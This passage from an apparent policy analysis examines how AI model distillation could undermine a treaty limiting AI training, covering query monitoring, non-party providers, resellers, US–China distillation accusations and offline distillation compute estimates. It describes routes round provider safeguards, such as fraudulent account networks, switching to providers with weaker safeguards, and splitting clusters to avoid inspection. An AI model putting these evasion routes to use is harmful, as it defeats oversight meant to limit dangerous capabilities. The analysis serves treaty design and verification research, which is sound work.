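Every student scored below its teacher, and smaller students lost more. The smallest student kept most of R1's ability in general maths but less than half of its score on GPQA, a science test. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed would get 25%.

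Distillation works better for a narrow skill than for general ability. Epoch estimates that distillation cut the computing needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for GPQA. Across a broad range of skills, Epoch guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage in computing without closing it. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which Epoch treats as distilled, do nearly as well as the full versions on many tests but are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

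Kimi K3, released in July, may be an example of a student with a gap in its abilities. It did well on general tests, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models in building software exploits. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained few examples of the skill.

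That is a plausible guess about an unproven accusation. Moonshot might simply have spent less effort on hacking skills. The weakness did not last long among open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports their finding with its own experiment, in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

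Kratsios makes a broader claim about distilled models in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, calling copied outputs "fragile foundations" whose reliability developers should doubt. He speaks for the accusing side, and his memo, as Axios describes it, gives no test results. The R1 scores support a weaker claim, that distilled models lose some ability and that how much they lose depends on the skill.

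### How a student can pass its teacher

A distiller can keep training the student after it has learned from the teacher's answers. The usual next step is reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Because the program doesn't rely on the teacher to check results, the teacher's ability doesn't limit how capable the student can become.

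In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) further trained the 32-billion-parameter student of R1 on maths and coding problems. This raised its average on two competition-maths tests and a coding test from 57.8% to 72.8%. The student then beat R1 on both maths tests and roughly matched it in coding. A program can easily check answers in these subjects. The same training would be harder for a skill such as planning a laboratory experiment, where checking an answer may take weeks.

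Epoch argues that developers who want broad reasoning ability need large-scale reinforcement learning even if they use distillation, which mostly gives them a better starting point. Such training uses more compute than copying answers does, so it is more likely to cross a treaty's reporting threshold.

Several teachers together can also produce a student better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models only on games between people rated 1000 or lower, and the models played at a level of about 1500. Different players make different mistakes, so the move most of them favour tends to be better than a typical player's move. The effect disappeared when the training games came from players rated up to 1500, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the games. This evidence comes from chess players rather than language models, but a distiller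 could exploit the same effect by taking the most common answer from several uncovered models.

This weakens one conclusion from the invented example. Recruiting E changes nothing if a distiller uses a single teacher, but monitoring E has some value if the distiller combines D and E and they make different mistakes.

### When the margin is too high or too low

Let *f*(*x*) be the final ability of a state's student after it learns from a teacher of ability *x* and goes through any further training. The real benefit of monitoring is then *f*(*T*) − *f*(*U*), and the protected margin is accurate only if this equals *T* − *U*.

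The estimate still holds if every student ends up 5 points below its teacher, because the students of A and D then score 95 and 85, a difference of 10. But if the state can train only a small student that never scores above 92, it gains at most 2 points by using A instead of D, and the 10-point margin overstates what monitoring protects. Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect. If it brought the students of both teachers to 100, the only effect of monitoring A would be the extra time and computing the state needs to train D's student.

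If a state could train a model scoring 93 without any teacher and without breaking the treaty, denying it D would make no difference, so the subtraction should use the higher of *U* and the score the state can reach alone. The margin is also too high if the monitors at A, B and C miss well-disguised campaigns, because it assumes that the state cannot use a monitored teacher. The margin will shrink if an uncovered provider learns from monitored ones.

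*T* can also be misleading. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get them with safeguards on. Refusals already make a skill harder to distil, so attributing the whole gap between the American models and Kimi K3 (20 tasks to none) to query monitoring would count the same protection twice. A model that its developer never releases raises the same problem, because outsiders can't query it. A measure of what monitoring adds should set *T* to the score of the best model that customers can use, with its refusals in place.

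The margin can also be too low if developers have tuned an uncovered model to public tests, because its measured score will exceed its real ability and make *U* too high. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a treaty body that relied on DeepSeek's chosen tests would have credited monitoring with two months of delay, instead of the eight months it would have found using CAISI's tests.

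## Providers in states outside the treaty

A treaty cannot order a company in a non-party state to monitor queries, so the capability of the best unmonitored teacher model may depend on what that company decides. The company might not care whether customers distil its model, it might profit when monitoring elsewhere sends customers to it, or it might be acting on its government's orders. Resellers in non-party states need separate treatment, because the model they sell may run in a party state where it is already monitored.

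### Indifferent and profiting providers

An indifferent provider does not object to monitoring but has no reason to pay for it. Many developers of open-weight models are indifferent, since anyone who wants to copy their model can download it. A company with a closed model may be indifferent because it is small and nobody has yet undercut it with a copy.

A treaty body would be able to see an outside provider's prices, terms of use and sign-up page, but not whether it monitors for distillation. To find out, the treaty body could buy accounts, run a harmless imitation of a distillation campaign and see whether the provider reacts. A provider with little interest in monitoring might agree to it if someone else supplied the software and paid the running costs. It might also start on its own if it loses sales to copies of its model, since it would then have the same commercial reason to monitor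 as Anthropic and Google.

A provider that profits from displaced customers would probably turn down free monitoring software, so offering it is an easy way to test whether a provider does this. Other signs would be advertisements that promise not to keep queries or check identities, and a jump in business soon after the parties tighten their rules.

The distillers themselves would bring these providers little money. Epoch AI thought 4 billion tokens would be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, which would cost $40,000 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens. The largest campaign on record, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges, each made up of one request and its answer. If each exchange used 2,000 tokens, the campaign would have used about 300 billion tokens, costing about $3 million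 at the same price.

Such volumes would also be hard to spot in usage statistics. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article by Chen and Li (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites figures from the aggregator OpenRouter. In the week to 6 September, OpenRouter's customers used 14.7 trillion tokens of one model from the Chinese company Tencent, 379% more than the week before. A campaign of Alibaba's size, carried out entirely within that week, would have made up 2% of that total.

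The larger gain for an outside provider would come from ordinary customers who dislike identity checks and stored queries. To change the provider's behaviour, the treaty parties would have to threaten something worth more than that business, such as its sales in their markets. Their leverage therefore depends on how much of the provider's revenue comes from those markets.

### Providers under government direction

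A government might order a provider to help another state distil the provider's model, as a favour to an ally or to weaken a treaty it dislikes. This is the hardest case to observe. The provider could claim to monitor its queries but exempt the favoured customer. The government could also make the provider hand over a copy of the model, and the student model's developer would then not need to send the provider any queries. A treaty body would have to rely on intelligence, leaked documents or unexplained abilities in the student model. Any pressure or inducement would have to target the government, because the provider does not make the decision.

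There is no public example of a government ordering a company to provide a teacher model for distillation. The evidence about state involvement concerns the companies training student models, and even there the US government has accused Beijing of something short of directing them.

### Resellers of a monitored model

A reseller abroad hides its customers from the model's host. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial proxy services that sell access there by opening many accounts under false identities. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

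A treaty body with access to the host's records would see groups of accounts that behave alike, and could often identify the reseller before identifying its customers. It could act without the non-party state's cooperation, because the reseller depends on accounts at a host in a party state, and the host can close them or demand proof of identity. Closing accounts one at a time achieves little, because the reseller opens more. Anthropic now tries to trace whole groups of accounts to one organisation and ban them together.

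Some resellers also save their users' conversations and sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. The questions came from real users with real purposes, so a monitor looking for an unnatural concentration of topics would probably have found nothing wrong with them. SenseTime did use Claude directly to write its distillation software and run the training, but a more careful buyer would not have to contact the provider. Monitoring every provider would still miss such a buyer unless the rules also stopped intermediaries from storing and selling answers.

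Resellers may also be hard to recognise. Anthropic found that a shell company owned by MiniMax, another Chinese developer, sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and did not disclose its owner. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of forwarding almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. If that is right, anyone who distilled from Kimi through Moonshot's service in that period may have been partly copying Claude, and a treaty body that tested Kimi the same way could have measured the wrong model.

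### The dispute between American and Chinese companies

The closest existing test of this problem is the dispute over Chinese companies' use of American models. American companies monitor their own models for commercial reasons, and China has accepted no duty to help them. The accusations of distillation come mainly from those companies and the US government, which want to protect a lead over Chinese competitors. Anthropic also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and argued in its first disclosure that distillation strengthens the case for them.

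On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
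|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | | |

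The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Distillation may have grown that much, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding it. The totals include only the campaigns Anthropic noticed, and they cover periods of different lengths. For example, DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

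Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular companies by comparing network addresses, account data and technical traces, and in some cases other American companies had seen the same actors. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched some Moonshot data to the public profiles of senior staff. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could check it, but the records are private. A treaty body would need access to such records, since an accused state is unlikely to accept a competitor's claims without them.

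The case of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model at the time, illustrates the difficulty. In July, the White House's Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled it on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who said the evidence was missing. Anthropic's September report covers that period, but it describes Z.ai as the distiller targeting Fable and says most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Claude Opus, a weaker model. The report presents only selected cases, so this does not disprove Kratsios's allegation. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

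On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation by six Chinese AI companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said the campaigns dated back to late 2024. They also recommended that American providers quietly give suspected distillers altered answers. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

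The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the state's alleged role as tacit encouragement without direction. A treaty would have to treat a government that knows about distillation and does nothing differently from one that orders it. The first might be persuaded to enforce a rule against its companies, but enforcement by the second would be useless.

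China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The ministry said distillation was common practice, including among American companies, and accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance and called for cooperation. Chen and Li add that the advisory contained no evidence. That is too strong, because the advisory gave details about companies and models, although outsiders would find these hard to verify.

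US Commerce Department officials had already raised the subject privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. That leaves a possible but narrow opening for a treaty. The two governments would have to agree on which distillation is illegitimate, and a treaty meant to limit dangerous abilities would also need to cover some distillation that involves no theft, such as copying a model with its provider's consent.

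The Chinese government also has a policy reason to resist a broad ban on distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but does not instruct companies to distil American models.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. How much a treaty body could gain by cutting off outside providers depends partly on which account is right.

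The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek researchers estimated internally in October that their lag behind the best American models could grow from three to six months to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. By that estimate, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months, which is a large share of its lag, but the company would still be less than a year behind without it. The estimate seems closer to the view of those who named several causes, though it covers only one company and was reported second-hand.

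The two governments did not settle the matter when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account did not mention distillation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but it is a weak source.

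Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders had agreed in September to create a channel for AI safety. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

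### Where distillers went when conditions changed

If a monitored provider blocks a distiller, the distiller may give up, find another way to reach the same model, or distill a different one. The last two responses are displacement, and they determine how useful it is to monitor some providers while others stay outside the treaty.

| Company | What changed | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Anthropic released a new model | Sent nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours |
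| Alibaba | Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts | Quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts |
| Z.ai | Fable's safeguards spoiled its attempt to copy hacking skills | Moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model |
| Moonshot | OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy | Began distilling models from Google and Meta |

MiniMax switched because Anthropic had released a better teacher, not to escape a restriction, so this example mainly shows how quickly a distiller can redirect an existing operation. Alibaba was responding to a ban, but it kept the same teacher and changed only the accounts. According to The Next Web, the US agencies found more generally that operators automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

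Z.ai's case is closer to the problem a treaty should address, because the company switched to another provider's model as its teacher. Anthropic says that Z.ai's employees switched because they judged the other provider's safeguards to be weaker. They were looking for the provider that was easiest to distill from among those with a good enough model. A state evading a treaty would choose a provider in the same way.

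Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta models for distillation is the most recent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, cites a Reuters report from 26 November in which a person familiar with the company said that Google's and Meta's latest releases had made them attractive substitutes, but that safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work. Another person told Reuters that better safeguards were partly responsible for delays to Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

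Those delays suggest that partial coverage can delay distillers somewhat, but the evidence is weak. It comes from anonymous sources, and new US limits on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November, could delay the same models further. Besides monitoring, the American companies blocked requests and hid or shortened their models' reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training. A treaty that required providers only to report suspicious queries might delay a distiller less.

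CyberScoop reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models and DeepSeek of distilling a dozen, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A company distilling that many models can continue if it loses access to one.

In all these examples, distillers switched between accounts, routes and American models. None of them moved to a teacher in a country outside the monitored group. The best closed models were all American, so a Chinese company that wanted a better teacher than its own model had little to gain from leaving them. The speed of the moves in the table suggests that distillers would have switched readily if a provider in a non-party state had offered an equally good model.

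Anthropic's records probably would not show a distiller moving to an unmonitored provider. Anthropic can observe only the distillers who use its own services, so one that left would look like a customer who had stopped buying. A treaty body should therefore not take a fall in detected campaigns as proof that distillation has fallen.

### When the outside provider is also a student

A provider outside the treaty can distil a monitored model, and others can then distil the provider's own model. If the American accusations are correct, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled closed American models. Both companies have published models that anyone can download and distil.

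One such chain may already exist. According to CyberScoop, the US agencies say that DeepSeek used American models to generate training data for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek then distilled R1 into a Qwen model, which He, Liu and colleagues trained further. They never had to query an American company, so a monitor at such a company could have acted only at the first step, when DeepSeek allegedly used the American models.

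Monitoring can also limit how much a provider outside the treaty improves by distilling from a monitored model, an effect that the initial protected margin does not show. In the invented example with five hosts, the monitored host A scores 100 and the unmonitored host D scores 90. Suppose D's next model would score 96 if D could distil from A, but 91 if it could not. If the other scores stay the same, the margin after D's release would be 4 points with distillation and 9 without it. Good monitoring at A would therefore preserve five points of the margin even though D never joined, and anyone who later distilled from D would have a weaker teacher.

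This would work only if A and the other parties monitored about equally well, since D could otherwise learn from B, which scores 97. The benefit also applies only to future models, because A cannot lower the score of a model that D has already released.

The size of the benefit depends on how much of an outside provider's ability is its own. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese models' abilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a great deal and is comparatively easy to reduce. They ask how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American companies slowed down. Under a treaty, the equivalent question is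 how fast an outside provider could advance with no new models from treaty members to copy. Distillation could take it quickly towards the members' best existing models, but it would need its own research and computing power to get far beyond them.

Companies in party states could also be customers of providers outside the treaty whose models are used for distillation, and the treaty could regulate those companies directly. According to Chen and Li, China's Commerce Ministry said in July that many American AI companies had used Chinese models for distillation. The ministry has an interest in making that claim, but Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

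No monitor can reach answers that an outside provider has already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. In the 2024 project that AsiaOne describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. A team can reuse such a collection to train later student models, or pass it on. The longer the parties take to start monitoring, the more of this material will exist, although answers from old models lose value as better teacher models appear.

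Monitoring can also give early warning of a new teacher model outside the treaty. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and confirmed the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. The queries focused on programming and using software tools. A treaty body with similar records could learn that a non-party provider was preparing a stronger model and decide which skills to test first when it came out.

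## Distilling from open-weight models without any provider

A state that distils from an open-weight model does not need a provider, inside the treaty or outside it. Its developers download the model's weights once, load them onto their own chips and generate as many answers as they want. In this process, called offline distillation, the questions and answers never leave the developers' machines, so no provider has a query log that a monitor could examine.

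Download records are weak evidence of distillation. A site that distributes weights can record who downloaded them, but thousands of people may download a popular model for ordinary reasons, and a distiller can get a copy from a mirror site or on a hard drive. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, take up 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026) and fit on one consumer drive.

### How downloaded weights differ from an API

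| | Closed model through an API | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the questions | The provider and any reseller | Only the distiller |
| Number of queries | Price, rate limits and account bans restrict it | Only the distiller's chips restrict it |
| Token probabilities | Many providers restrict them | The distiller gets all of them |
| Reasoning text | OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries for some models | Complete |
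| First words of the answer | Some providers let customers write them, but newer Claude models do not | The distiller can write them |
| Changes to the output | The provider can filter, shorten or corrupt it | None, unless the developer trained them into the weights |

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* describes a distiller by its query budget (how many requests it can make), its data budget (how many different questions it has) and what the interface lets it send and see. A distiller that downloads the weights has full access to the model, and only its own chips limit how many queries it can run. Its data budget stays the same, because it still has to write, buy or generate good questions, which are hard to produce. But it can ask each question many times and keep the best answer.

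Downloading a model has less advantage over using its developer's API when the API already shows the model's reasoning. Moonshot AI's API returns Kimi K3's reasoning along with its answer, according to the model's download page, *Kimi K3*. Someone distilling Kimi K3 would therefore download it mainly for secrecy and for the token probabilities.

### Letting the teacher score the student

Token probabilities make a more efficient kind of distillation possible. Ordinarily, the student learns from answers that the teacher wrote. When the student later makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it reaches a point that none of its examples covered, and its errors pile up. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts instead. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up by an American AI company, describes the procedure:

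1. The student attempts a problem.
2. The teacher processes the attempt and calculates, for each token, how likely it would have been to produce that token at that point.
3. A program compares this probability with the student's own.
4. Training makes the student less likely to produce the tokens that the teacher rates as improbable.

The penalty for a token is log *p* − log *q*, where *p* is the student's probability for it and *q* is the teacher's. If the student gives a token 50% probability and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. If both give it 50%, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over the student's attempts is called the reverse KL divergence.

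In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The penalties fell on the tokens where its reasoning went wrong. The wrong final answer drew no penalty because it followed from everything before it. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single grade, without showing where the mistake was.

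Alibaba's Qwen3 team compared the two methods from a similar starting point. Thinking Machines reproduces the team's results on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

| Training | AIME score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

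On sixteen chips of the same speed, the reinforcement learning would take about 47 days and the on-policy distillation less than five. A treaty that relies on small clusters being slow would therefore protect less than the training time for reinforcement learning suggests.

On-policy distillation is rarely possible through a closed API, because the provider would have to return probabilities for text that the customer submitted. Even with the weights, comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary requires the teacher and student to share one, so the easiest student is a smaller model from the teacher's own family (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026, *Distillation Traps and Guards*). Comparing scores for whole answers avoids this requirement but gives the student less information.

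On-policy distillation also transfers skills better than facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) built artificial tasks in which they could give the teacher extra facts, extra skill at combining facts, or both. Across four models, the students picked up the skill but very few of the facts. Forward KL, which penalises a student for missing things the teacher would have said, restored the transfer of facts. Ordinary training on the teacher's answers has the same aim. A state with downloaded weights can use both methods. It could rely on on-policy distillation to make a model reason better about software flaws, but would probably need ordinary distillation too if it wanted the model to have detailed knowledge of pathogens.

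### Developers who use open-weight teachers openly

Most leading developers now use on-policy distillation, but usually with their own models as teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate experts for different fields and then distilled them into DeepSeek-V4. A developer that reports using the method has therefore not necessarily distilled another developer's model.

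Other developers name the outside models they distill from. Thinking Machines started with Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, and trained it on 400,000 prompts from a public collection, with answers generated by QwQ-32B, another open-weight Alibaba model. The student reached 60% on AIME. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts then raised its score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score if the earlier trend had continued.

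*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA's report on its 550-billion-parameter model, names OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the source of training examples in maths, science and following instructions. A Chinese model, MiniMax 2.1, supplied worked examples of difficult web searches. NVIDIA also used part of OpenResearcher, a public dataset of more than 97,000 records of GPT-OSS-120B researching questions step by step. The dataset's creators gave the model a simulated browser and a local index of 15 million web documents, so the searches also ran offline. These examples were among many sources of training data, and Nemotron's scores don't show how much each teacher model contributed.

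A student's developer may not have to run a teacher. NVIDIA published a large set of questions and answers that it had generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on this set. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists about 337 billion tokens from the same set in its model's training data. The developers repeated this material three to six times, so it made up about 7% of all the text in training. Anyone who downloads such a set gets the teacher's answers without needing the chips to generate them.

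### What the licences allow

These developers had no reason to hide what they did, because the models' licences allowed it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed users to distil it. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict training on a model's outputs.

Some licences set conditions that carry over to models trained on the data. *EngGPT2* warns that anyone who distributes a model trained on NVIDIA's dataset must meet requirements from both the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. The licensing of the data's sources can be a bigger obstacle than the teacher model's licence. NVIDIA kept only about 21,700 of the OpenResearcher records because the sources of the rest were not cleared for commercial use.

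Moonshot's licence conditions apply to large businesses. Its licence for Kimi K2, a 2025 model, required companies with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Willison quotes both clauses. Neither would affect a government laboratory that trained a student model for its own use.

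A treaty could not rely on stricter licences. A licence lets a developer sue, but a lawsuit would achieve little against a state that denies having trained anything. A new licence for the next version of a model also would not cover copies of the current one.

### The computing an offline distiller needs

Suppose a state wants 5 billion tokens of answers, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for distilling DeepSeek-R1. It has sixteen H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft would let it keep outside a declared facility. Its teacher model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Most large open-weight models work this way, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token.

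Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on one takes about six. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the totals are:

- Teacher: 2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^9) = 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP
- Student: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^9) = 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP

At their peak, the sixteen chips perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, so suppose the teacher runs at 10% of the peak and the student trains at 35%. Generating the text then takes 2.3 days, and training the student takes 2.0 days. The student's training run is less than a tenth of the size that the draft would require a state to report.

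The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Teacher's time | Student's time | Student's training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2.3 days | 2.0 days | 9.6 × 10^20 |
| Teacher runs at 2% of peak speed | 11.7 days | 2.0 days | 9.6 × 10^20 |
| Teacher uses 55 billion parameters at a time, like Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.0 days | 2.0 days | 9.6 × 10^20 |
| Teacher uses 104 billion at a time, like Kimi K3 | 7.6 days | 2.0 days | 9.6 × 10^20 |
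| Student has 8 billion parameters | 2.3 days | 0.5 days | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| 52 billion tokens of answers | 24 days | 21 days | 1.0 × 10^22 |

Only the last case reaches the reporting threshold, after more than six weeks of work. The training times are conservative estimates. Scher and colleagues assume faster, lower-precision arithmetic and estimate that the same cluster would train nearly three times as fast.

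Thinking Machines' experiment is consistent with this. Its published figures add up to 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP for the student, about a twentieth of the reporting threshold, and 9.3 × 10^20 FLOP for the teachers. The whole project would take about eight days with the same chips and rates of use as in the starting example. The teachers' figure is probably too high, because Thinking Machines calculated the final stage for a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used one with 8 billion.

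Memory is a tighter limit than computing power. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 GB. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB, which would fit and leave some room for the model's working data. Nemotron 3 Ultra would take up 550 GB at one byte per parameter, and Mistral Large 4 about 525 GB at half a byte. But Kimi K3, at 1,560 GB, would not fit. Compressing it to three bits per parameter would bring it down to 1,050 GB, probably with some loss of quality.

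The draft's memory limit therefore makes offline use of the strongest open-weight models harder, although Scher and colleagues included it to stop people from spreading a large training run over many small clusters. A state could still run Kimi K3 in a declared facility, where using an existing model is permitted.

Memory also limits the student's size. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must store several other numbers alongside each weight. A 32-billion-parameter student would need about 512 GB, and one with 80 billion would fill all sixteen chips. A distiller can reduce the memory needed by training only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA. In Thinking Machines' tests, LoRA trailed full training by 13% after ordinary distillation but by only 6% after on-policy distillation.

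For on-policy distillation, the teacher and student would ideally be in memory together. A 1 TB teacher leaves no room to fully train a 32-billion-parameter student, but Mistral Large 4 leaves enough. With a larger teacher, the distiller would have to keep swapping the two models in and out of memory, or use two clusters.

Ordinary distillation would be simple to split between two clusters. Five billion tokens of text take only about 20 GB, so someone could generate the answers in one city and carry them to another on a memory stick. The draft forbids states from splitting a cluster to escape the limit, but these two clusters would have no network connection for inspectors to find.

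### Why distil a model that anyone can use

Offline distillation is less worrying than distillation from a closed model, because a state that has downloaded a teacher can already use it directly. Distilling from a closed model can give a state abilities that it could not download. Public teachers are also some months behind the best closed models.

Distillation is still useful to a state with few undeclared chips. The draft would let such a state train an existing open-weight model further, within limits, but full training of a trillion-parameter model needs around 16 TB of memory. A small student model distilled from the large one is much easier to improve. It is also easier to distribute, since a 32-billion-parameter model fits on one H100 at two bytes per parameter.

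A student model can also learn from several teachers with different strengths. NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and a state might try the same with public models such as Kimi and Mistral Large 4. If the models' vocabularies differed, the state could fall back on training the student on the teachers' written answers.

None of this would clearly violate the MIRI draft. Article I prohibits activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but only as described in the rest of the agreement, and no other article covers distillation with a training run this small.

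Scher and colleagues defend the 10^22 threshold because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. This is less reassuring for a student model, which can acquire abilities from a teacher trained with far more computing. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, several thousand times as much as the student in the example. They accept that if a model is dangerous just to run, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Their draft covers only training because controls on use would be more invasive.

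### Why a release cannot be undone

When a model's weights are already public, a treaty body has no provider it can ask to start monitoring. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few partners, authorities might be able to stop further spread, but they would struggle to verify that no partner had made another copy.

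A developer could not prove that it had deleted a model, even one it had never released. Training normally leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

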